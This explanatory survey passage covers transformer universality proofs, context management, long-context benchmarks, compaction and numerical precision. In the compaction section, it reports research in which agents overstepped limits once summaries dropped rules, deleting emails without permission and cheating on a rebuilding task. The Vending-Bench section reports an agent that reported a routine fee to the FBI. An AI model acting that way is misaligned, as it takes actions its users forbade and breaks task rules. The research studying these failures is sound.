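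The construction by Schuurmans and colleagues is extremely slow. The two-token window holds a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, and the model rewrites the first symbol at the back of the queue. A symbol can therefore pick up a mark from its right-hand neighbour, which moves the mark one place left. In a queue of n symbols, each such move takes n − 1 calls to the model.

To move one place right, a mark has to travel left all the way round the ring. To stop it in the correct place, the construction adds a second mark, which moves one place only when the first has gone all the way round. With n symbols, a right move takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 calls in total. For 1,000 symbols, that is 998,002,001 calls, compared with 999 for a left move.

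Schuurmans and colleagues tested whether an existing language model could simulate a universal Turing machine. They converted a known machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They then wrote a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly, without any change to its weights. Checking each rule individually covers runs of any length, because the model never receives any other input. The argument requires the model to always give the same output for the same input.

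### Reading and writing external memory

A model whose memory has addresses doesn't need to send everything round a ring. Schuurmans built such a system in 2023, in which the memory is a table of named entries and the model is the processor. One entry contains the next prompt. Software fetches it, inserts the values it refers to, calls the model and stores any assignments the model writes. The software repeats this until the next instruction is to halt.

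Schuurmans used this set-up to run the same 15-state universal machine on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each state has its own prompt. In the first state, for example, the model has to write back the symbol it reads and move right, staying in that state if the symbol is 1 and switching to the second state if it is 0. The software stores the head's position in memory and adds or subtracts one when the head moves. Each machine step takes one call to the model, whatever the length of the tape.

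There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so 29 tests cover every case. The model passed all 29. The software between the model and the memory does only simple pattern matching and integer updates, which a finite automaton can perform, so it could not make the system universal by itself.

Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, the prompts had to be very terse, and "if, then, otherwise" instructions did not work reliably. Cui and colleagues add that the tests are experimental evidence and do not explain how a transformer carries out these operations. Still, the proof about this particular model requires only that the 29 tests succeed and that the model's outputs are deterministic.

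The table below, based on the comparison by Cui and colleagues, shows how much the manager affects what a model can compute. The model's window and precision are fixed in every row.

| Context manager | What it stores outside the window | Power of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes, with a fixed maximum length | only input not yet read | at most regular languages |
| Appends one token per step to a queue | a queue as long as the input | linear space |
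| Appends one or two tokens per step | a queue that can grow | universal |
| Reads and writes external memory | any number of named entries | universal |

### Erasing finished work

Researchers designed every rule in these demonstrations by hand, but a model can also learn to manage its own context. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to mark parts of their traces for deletion. The model generates one marker when it starts a subproblem, a second between the working and the answer, and a third when the answer is complete. Software then deletes the working and the markers and keeps the answer. Subproblems can contain further subproblems, much as functions in a program can call other functions.

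Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed size can use this method to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps in s cells. The model generates a number of tokens proportional to t, and the maximum length of the text is proportional to s. This takes far less computation than Li and Wang's single queue, but the model's numerical precision has to increase with input length.

Erasing is especially useful in searches. One test problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when it must hold for every value of some variables and at least one value of others. The obvious method tries both values of each variable, and a trace that keeps everything grows exponentially with the number of variables. But once a branch of the search is finished, only its result matters. If the model erases the rest, the longest text it must hold at once grows only in proportion to the depth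 of the search. With ten variables, erasing cut this maximum from 151,661 tokens to 649. On satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a formula true, it cut the maximum from 13,804 tokens to 2,507.

At ten variables, models that erased their work answered all the test questions correctly on both problems. Models with the same architecture and window but ordinary traces got 73% on the first problem and 50% on satisfiability, which is no better than guessing. A 25-million-parameter model with a 2,048-token window also solved 97% of Einstein's puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in each of five houses and what they own.

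The model cannot look up or recheck what it has erased, so if the same subproblem comes up again, the model has to solve it again. The Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, are a standard example. A program that computes the 30th directly from this rule, without storing any results, makes about 2.7 million calls to itself, while a program that stores each result needs only about 30.

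Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, therefore added a memory to PENCIL, along with markers for reading from it and writing to it. In the worst case, the memory reduces an exponential amount of work to a polynomial amount, though it does not enlarge the class of problems the system can solve. The savings depend on how often subproblems recur. For finding the longest sequence of letters that two strings share in the same order, traces were at least ten times shorter at every size tested. For the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit, the memory saved tokens only once there were about seven items. For finding shortest paths in a network with an algorithm that never repeats a subproblem, the extra reading and writing doubled the number of tokens.

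### Do agents inherit this power?

An agent is a system that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools and stored notes. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines one with two transformers, a memory and a few simple tools. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to continue and what to do next, and the other carries out the operation. The tools select the relevant part of the memory, write the result back, check whether to stop and extract the final output. The tools are the same for every task and run in time proportional to the length of the text they process.

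They prove that, for every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. The agent needs at most one more cycle than the machine has steps. The size and precision of its transformers depend on the machine's rule table but not on the length of the input. However, the deciding transformer receives the entire memory in each cycle, so the theorem does not limit the size of its context window. Schuurmans's 2023 system is closer to deployed models in this respect, because each prompt contains only one instruction and one tape symbol. The head's position, a number that can keep growing, stays in the memory.

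Qiao and colleagues also compared agents against single model calls on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators each. In the single-call condition, the model could write out its reasoning but had to finish in one response. In the agent condition, the model chose the next operation, and a tool fetched the operator and its two numbers. The model then calculated the result, and another tool put it into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether a result was correct.

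On expressions with 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better or worse, since each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The results for GLM-4.5-Air over all 1,300 expressions show where the errors occurred.

| | Single call | Agent |
|---|---|---|
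| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

An expression with 30 operators takes up a tiny part of a modern context window, so the single calls did not fail for lack of space. The agent also used many more calls, and all three models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about inputs of unlimited length, but it shows that short, separate steps with an external record can help even when the whole problem fits in the window. Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation and 66 from calculating it incorrectly, and the memory stored these wrong results in the same way as correct ones.

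## How well do models use the context they have?

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each have a window of a million tokens and can also output at most 128,000. According to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also support up to a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

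The erasing machine's run on 1,000 symbols, which takes about 502,500 tokens in the standard construction, now fits in one context window. But a model that can output only 128,000 tokens at a time would have to write it in four parts. OpenAI also doubles its input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens.

### Finding facts, ignoring filler and coping with length

A model can go wrong on a long input because it fails to find the relevant facts, because irrelevant text distracts it, or because length itself impairs its reasoning. In the best-known test, the needle in a haystack, the model has to retrieve one fact hidden in unrelated text, so the test is a weak measure of reasoning.

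Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs lower accuracy even when a model can find the facts it needs. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts and question word for word, to check that it could find them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

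To reduce distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the filler essays with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48 points on a very easy task, adding up three of 50 listed numbers. They then masked the filler so that attention could not reach it. The model now worked from the same tokens as in the short version, only further apart, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. Llama also lost up to 20 points when the spaces came first and the facts stood right before the question, so distance does not fully explain the losses. Du and colleagues connect these losses to training, which biases models towards some positions over others.

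Larger models of the time were less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points and Gemini's rose by 6. Length alone can therefore reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the task. A simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the copy in a fresh context. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on the mathematics problems.

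Tests at the full length of current context windows suggest that length now matters less than how much searching a task requires. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) uses long inputs built from the reference lists of scientific papers, mixed with unrelated text. For example, the model has to decide whether a chain of citations connects two papers. The papers all appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

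When the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but Tran and Saparov used at most 100 questions per setting, so the results cannot rule out a real loss of 20 points for Gemini. The type of filler made no clear difference. Longer citation chains lowered accuracy even when the input stayed at 200,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% on chains of up to 16 papers but 59% on chains of 32, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell below 50% at chains of only eight.

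One variation suggests this is because Luna gave up the search early whenever a negative answer was available, although every fact it needed was in the window. On multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the listed papers was connected to the starting paper, Luna scored 68%. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, Luna's score fell to 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and it generated roughly half as many tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

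How well small models use their context also depends on the task, and the differences appear at much shorter lengths. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks, with 30 trials at each length. The model found a fact at a fixed position in every trial, up to 28,000 tokens. It picked out the most common words correctly 90% of the time at 28,000 tokens, but it tracked a variable through six steps correctly only about 30% of the time at 16,000 tokens.

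Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, attribute such differences to how the work grows with the input. Finding one fact takes the same amount of reasoning however long the text is, and they report that frontier models do it reliably at more than a million tokens. Other questions depend on nearly every line, or on nearly every pair of lines. GPT-5, which accepted inputs of up to 272,000 tokens, scored 44% on questions about every line at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 out of 100 on questions about pairs at 32,000.

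How much of its context a model can use depends on the task. *Beyond Context Length* cites results from RULER, a 2024 benchmark on which most models' effective context rarely exceeded half the advertised length. By 2025, the usable share of the window was nearly all of it for looking up a fact, less than half for GPT-5 on tasks involving every line, and less than an eighth on tasks involving every pair. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash could follow citations across 922,000 tokens with moderate accuracy. GraphNIAH did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

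The position of evidence in the context window still affects how well models use it. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of evidence near the middle of inputs that were 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

### What summaries leave out

An agent that works for hours can fill even a million-token window. Its harness (the software that builds the model's context, stores its notes and runs its tools) then usually summarizes the context, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives two reasons for compaction: the window's hard limit and "context rot", the decline in quality that begins before the window is full.

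*RECAP* (2026) includes a typical summarization instruction, which has the model write a handoff note to another agent with progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. Its harness also keeps the original task prompt and the latest action with its result. Other harnesses replace the whole history with the summary, so a rule from the first message stays in context only if the summary repeats it.

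Compaction often does little harm to an agent's work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks, such as replicating research papers and rebuilding programs, and triggered compaction at settings from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 went through at least 15 compactions per run at 160,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 on paper replication at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Losing context matters less in these tasks because the agent can reread its code and results from disk.

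Rules have no such backup. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were explicitly told to include constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule never returns. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, and Opus 4.6's only 0.51. In these runs, the agents that cheated began before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started.

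*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked lost rules to behaviour. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so forgetting was not the only cause.

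*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the summary's effect more directly by holding the task, the tools and the opportunity to break a rule constant. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included those limits, but did so in 87% of cases when it omitted them.

Estimates of how much compaction loses vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, 17% of the inserted constraints survived across the compaction methods they tested. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints in 44 real coding sessions. Differences in what they tested explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models, included two methods that preserved nothing, and built many of their test histories by joining unrelated conversations. In the coding sessions, over a third of the constraints described features to build, and summaries dropped only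 6% of these, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Keeping constraints out of the summary is more reliable. Wang and colleagues used a separate component to extract them and attach them to each new context, and over 90% of the constraints survived. Salle and colleagues instead saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

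### Calling the model on parts of the input

A harness can also keep material out of the main context from the start, for example by handing a subtask to a sub-agent. The sub-agent works in its own context window, which starts empty, and returns only a result. In most such systems, the main model has to write out every request, which limits how many subtasks it can delegate.

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models remove that limit. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than the input's length and opening. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. The results also stay in variables, so neither the input nor the answer has to fit in the window. The scores below are for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

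| Method | Questions about 6–11 million tokens of documents | Questions about nearly every line, 131,000 tokens | Questions about nearly every pair of lines, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code with up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

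Compaction helped greatly with the documents, even though the still smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, because most of the documents were irrelevant to any given question. An ordinary coding agent that could search the documents in a file did even better, scoring 94%. But neither approach helped much with the questions about pairs, where the coding agent scored 4.8.

The last column is the most informative, because GPT-5's window can hold eight inputs of 32,000 tokens. The model had room for the whole input but did not work through all the pairs by itself, whereas a program loop covers every pair. The score rose from 0.1 to 76, and the average cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.39. But the method does not suit every model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced parts of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reports redundant calls, broken output formats, long delays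 and runaway token use.

### Do long runs fail because the window is full?

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) suggests that when agents fail on long runs, the cause is often something other than a full context window. Its agents ran a simulated vending machine business, in which they ordered stock by email, filled the machine, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each step is easy, but most runs consumed about 25 million tokens. The agents received only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history and had tools for keeping notes.

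Every model had runs that collapsed, but the timing suggests that a full context was not the cause. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the 30,000-token context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context filled up, Claude 3.5 Haiku 24 days before and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000.

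The typical collapse began when the agent read a delivery date in an email and wrongly assumed that the goods had arrived that morning. It then tried to stock the machine and failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one Sonnet run declared the business closed and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Keeping notes didn't prevent such failures, since Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never looked them up.

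The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with only nine models the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.56 and 0.75. The harness also imposed the 30,000-token limit, while the models' own windows ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped only after the memory was full, so forgotten information may have contributed to some failures. But a growing context cannot explain a collapse that came weeks after the context stopped growing, and the misread emails were recent enough to still be in the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) accordingly treats the number of steps in a task, the length of a model's context and the persistence of its memory as three independent properties.

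More recent evidence points the same way. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. No run's record was longer than 200,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens, so a million-token context window could have held any of them in full. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting it before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

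## What does finite numerical precision take away?

Even when all the text a task needs fits in the context window, a model computes with numbers of fixed length. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits after a leading 1. With the leading 1, which the format doesn't need to store, each number has eight significant bits.

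### Counting and averaging with eight significant bits

The bfloat16 format has eight significant bits, which are enough to represent every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even numbers, and hardware rounds 257 to 256. A counter that adds 1 at each step therefore gets stuck at 256.

Averages have the same problem, and attention works by averaging. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so if an average starts at one of these numbers, rounding removes any change smaller than 1/512. For example, if 750 of 1,000 tokens have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, the average is 0.75. Changing one 0 to a 1 raises the average to 0.751, which rounds back to 0.75. With more than 512 such tokens, one can change without affecting the stored average. Rounding can also make different positions indistinguishable. The classic universality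 proof attaches the number 1/i to position i, but 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 round to the same bfloat16 number.

The other common formats, FP16 and FP32, have more significant bits.

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Contains every whole number up to | An average between 0.5 and 1 can miss one changed token beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 256 | 512 tokens |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 2,048 | 4,096 tokens |
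| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 33,554,432 tokens |

FP16 gets its extra digits by giving up range. Its largest number is 65,504, while bfloat16 and FP32 both reach about 3 × 10³⁸.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so adding 1 to their sum rounds up to 1.0078. But if the hardware adds 1 to either small number first, the result rounds to 1, and adding the other gives 1 again.

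These examples concern single numbers, but a model can use a vector with thousands of entries. It can store the number 1,000 as ten binary digits in separate entries, and each digit easily survives rounding. Low precision is therefore a serious limit only if the model can't spread its calculation over enough entries.

### One fixed model cannot do arithmetic at every length

Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it can write a trace of any length and read all of it. In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, every further "+1" changes the correct answer. But beyond a certain length, adding a particular number of "+1"s changes nothing in the model's computation, so the model writes the same trace and gives the same answer.

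The proof begins with the model's position codes. Many transformers use rotary codes, which turn query and key vectors by angles that depend on the distance between two tokens. If the model rounds every number to two decimal places, a full turn is 6.28 instead of 2π. A code that turns by 1.00 per token makes exactly 25 full turns in 157 tokens, so it gives the same angle at distance 157 as at distance zero. Every rotary code repeats within 628 positions at this precision, and within about 63 million positions at seven decimal places.

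The second part of the proof concerns the exponentials from which softmax calculates the attention weights. If the additional tokens' exponentials are small enough to round to zero (underflow), these tokens get no weight. Otherwise, equal terms accumulate in the softmax denominator until it exceeds the largest number in the format. The format then treats the denominator as infinite, and dividing by it gives every token a weight of zero. In both cases, the additional tokens leave the layer's output unchanged. The same argument applies to every layer, and then to every token the model generates.

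The overflow depends on the proof's number system, in which the largest number is 100 at two decimal places and 10 million at seven. Bfloat16 has a far larger range, so no realistic text would make the sum infinite. The theorem shows that a failure must eventually occur in the proof's number system, but it gives no reason to expect one within a million tokens.

Li and Wang also keep the precision constant, yet their model can carry out any computation. This is compatible with the theorem by Qiao and colleagues because Li and Wang adjust the window and the positional encoding to each task. Their encoding only has to mark the oldest and newest tokens, which takes very few bits in a window of any length, whereas the rotary encoding in the theorem follows one rounded formula at all lengths. Li and Wang's hard attention also involves no sum that could overflow.

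Qiao and colleagues overstate when they describe most earlier universality proofs as building a different model for each maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, use the same weights for every length.

### Why confidence fades as the text grows

With exact arithmetic, rotary codes need not repeat and sums cannot overflow. But a softmax model still divides its attention among more tokens as the text grows. If one token's score is 10 points higher than every other token's, it receives 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% in one of 100,000 and 2% in one of a million. In a fixed model of the kind Qiao and colleagues study, scores cannot exceed some maximum, so the weight of any single token eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the text.

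They use this to limit how much the model's output can change when one earlier token changes. After one layer, the effect on the last position is at most a constant times 1/n. In the second layer, the change also arrives indirectly, through all the positions in between. The first layer may have changed position 2 by up to 1/2, position 3 by up to 1/3 and so on, again up to a constant, and the average of these effects is about ln(n)/n. Each further layer contributes another factor of ln(n). For a model with L layers, the total effect is at most

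C × ln^(L−1)(n) / n,

where C depends on the model but not on the text. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers whose sensitivity matches this bound up to a constant factor, so nobody can improve its general form.

For any fixed L, the bound approaches zero as the text grows. In arithmetic, though, changing a single digit usually changes the answer. Given two long expressions that differ in one digit, the model must at some point choose different tokens, even though its token scores are almost the same for both. So the best token can be only slightly ahead of the runner-up. A model that always takes the most probable token may still be right, but one that samples at random will often pick the wrong token. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer of this kind can do arithmetic at every length while keeping the best token ahead by any fixed margin.

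This doesn't explain errors at the lengths current models handle. For a model with 32 layers, ln³¹(n)/n rises until n reaches about 3 × 10¹³ and stays above 1 until about 10⁶⁸. A single token can also still get 99.8% of the weight in a text of one million tokens if its score is 20 points above the others instead of 10.

Hard attention avoids this dilution. The softmax proof by Jiang and colleagues also avoids it, by using a factor of log n that removes the fixed maximum on scores. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an exact transformer is universal without extra assumptions.

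They also consider what training is likely to find. When two long inputs are nearly identical but require different output tokens, only a narrow range of values works for certain weights, and the width of that range approaches zero as the inputs get longer. If training ends at a random point in a continuous space of weights, there is zero probability that the model does arithmetic perfectly at every length by one prescribed sequence of steps. This standard is strict, since a model fails it by making a single error, even at an enormous length.

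The results on dilution and training apply only to exact arithmetic. In a rounded model, two different scores differ by at least one unit in the last digit, and later layers can amplify that difference. The space of possible weights is also finite, so any working combination has some chance of occurring. Rounding therefore removes the problem of fading confidence but introduces repeating positions and overflow.

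### Trading precision for size

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how precision affects how large a model must be to do arithmetic. It considers constant-depth models that write the digits of an answer without intermediate steps. Low precision means a constant number of bits per value, while standard precision means the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

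| Task | Model width at low precision | Model width at standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | grows with n² | constant |
| Add many numbers | grows faster than any power of the input length | constant |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | grows faster than any power of the input length | grows with n² |

Adding many numbers is difficult because no single value in the model can hold the running total. A constant-depth model with constant precision and reasonable size stays within AC0, a circuit class like TC0 but without MAJORITY gates. Adding up 1,001 bits would show whether more than half are 1s, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits of reasonable size cannot determine this. Unlike the claim that shallow models cannot combine long lists of rearrangements, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

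A trace can get around the limit because the model can write down each running total. Whether a real format counts as constant or logarithmic precision is a matter of interpretation. Every format in use has a constant number of bits, but Feng and colleagues treat 32-bit numbers as logarithmic, because 32 bits are enough for texts of around 100,000 tokens, and 4-bit and 8-bit formats as constant. In their tests with small trained models and Llama 3.1 8B, low precision had little effect on adding two numbers but clearly lowered accuracy on adding many numbers and on multiplying.

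Brösamle and Eckstein extend the idea of trading precision for size to whole Turing machines. They use the rounded softmax models described earlier, which get deeper and wider for longer runs. Nearly every value in their construction is −1, 0 or 1. The model stores each binary digit of a position in a separate vector entry, rather than storing the position as one large number, so 20 entries are enough to represent any of a million positions.

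The model finds the last write to a tape cell by binary search over earlier positions, using one layer per digit. Each match between a query and a key compares whole numbers, so the best score stays clearly ahead of the others at any length. Scaling up all the scores moderately is therefore enough to make softmax behave almost like hard attention, with weights of only about 13 needed for contexts of 65,536 tokens. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, by contrast, the gaps between scores shrink as the text grows.

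Rounding still introduces small errors. If three tokens tie for the highest score, each should get a weight of 1/3, which no binary format represents exactly. After every attention layer, a small network therefore moves each value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number. The next layer starts with exact values, so errors cannot build up across layers. This only works because there are few permitted values. If their number grew with the text, the correcting network would have to grow too.

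The correcting networks double the number of layers. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers, could then handle contexts of 65,536 tokens and simulate runs of at least about 8,000 steps. If the attention weights alone were left unrounded, the same model could simulate about half a billion steps. At practical lengths, model size therefore limits the simulation much more than the 16-bit format does.

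Their Sudoku experiments are consistent with this. The six-layer model that struggled with long traces did no better when they replaced bfloat16 with 32-bit values. Training it on 50 billion tokens instead of 20 billion helped with short traces but much less with long ones. Only adding two layers solved the problem.

The theoretical results differ mainly in what they allow to grow.

| Result | Stays fixed | Grows | Outcome |
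|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | weights, precision, position code | text | cannot do arithmetic at every length |
| Li and Wang | weights, precision | window, with a matching position code | can run any machine whose tape fits the window |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | weights | text, precision | can run any machine |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | almost all of the precision | text, depth, width | can run any machine up to a length chosen in advance |

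### Different hardware, different traces

In theory, a model that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces the same output on every run. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason at length. They ran each model in 12 settings, using one of two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. These settings change how the hardware splits up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers.

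The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 settings. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition math problems.

| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

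On a set of 30 problems, 9 percentage points is fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's score varied by only about one point. But the traces changed a great deal. In bfloat16, the length of the Qwen reasoning model's answer to an AIME problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens, compared with 211 for the ordinary Qwen model.

The runs diverge when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, while in another setting it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two traces were identical up to that word and differed afterward. Reasoning models often have such near-ties, and their traces are long, so their runs have many chances to diverge.

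Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced the source of the errors by giving low-precision and 32-bit versions of five open-weight models the same text and comparing their internal values token by token. On multiple-choice medical questions, small errors had almost no effect on the answers. Above a threshold, the share of changed answers rose sharply because the error had become larger than the usual gap between the scores of the top two options.

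Most of the error came from rounding between operations rather than from the arithmetic itself. Even in a 16-bit model, the hardware usually adds up products in 32-bit registers, then rounds the result to 16 bits before passing it to the next operation. So a sum inside one operation doesn't get stuck at 256 as the simple bfloat16 counter does, but the average that an attention layer passes on can still lose the contribution of a single token. The rounding errors then grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

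Even 1% of ordinary bfloat16's mean squared error would have exceeded the threshold, so typical errors would have to shrink more than tenfold. FP16 has three more significant bits, which reduces rounding errors only eightfold. This fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that FP16 often reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Running everything in 32 bits makes each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Zhu and colleagues propose a faster method, HEAL. It stores queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers, which use the available bits more efficiently for these values, and it computes a separate correction for what rounding removes from the inputs to matrix multiplications. HEAL gave answers as reproducible as those of the 32-bit version and made each token take 1.7 to 2.2 times as long.

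Rounding can change a trace without making it worse. When it turns "know" into "have", the new trace may reach the right answer where the old one failed, or the other way round. The standard deviations that Yuan and colleagues report measure how much results differ between settings. To tell whether bfloat16 lowers average accuracy, one has to compare averages over many runs. The distinction matters for universality because a universal machine must compute the right function but need not write the same intermediate steps every time.

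### Coarser weights, longer traces, lower accuracy

Much lower precision makes answers worse. To save memory and time, developers often quantize a trained model, storing its weights with fewer bits. With three bits, a weight can take at most eight values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by each group of 128 weights. Unlike the rounding differences between graphics processors, quantization permanently changes the weights, so the same distortion affects every token.

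In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Storing the weights in four bits, or everything in eight, did little damage. Stronger quantization lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning traces. These are the results for the smallest model on MATH-500. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods of choosing the quantized weights.

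| Version | Accuracy | Average trace |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

The 3-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions use the same number of bits, but their accuracy differs by almost 25 points, so the choice of values matters as well as their number. Larger models also lost less accuracy; the 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

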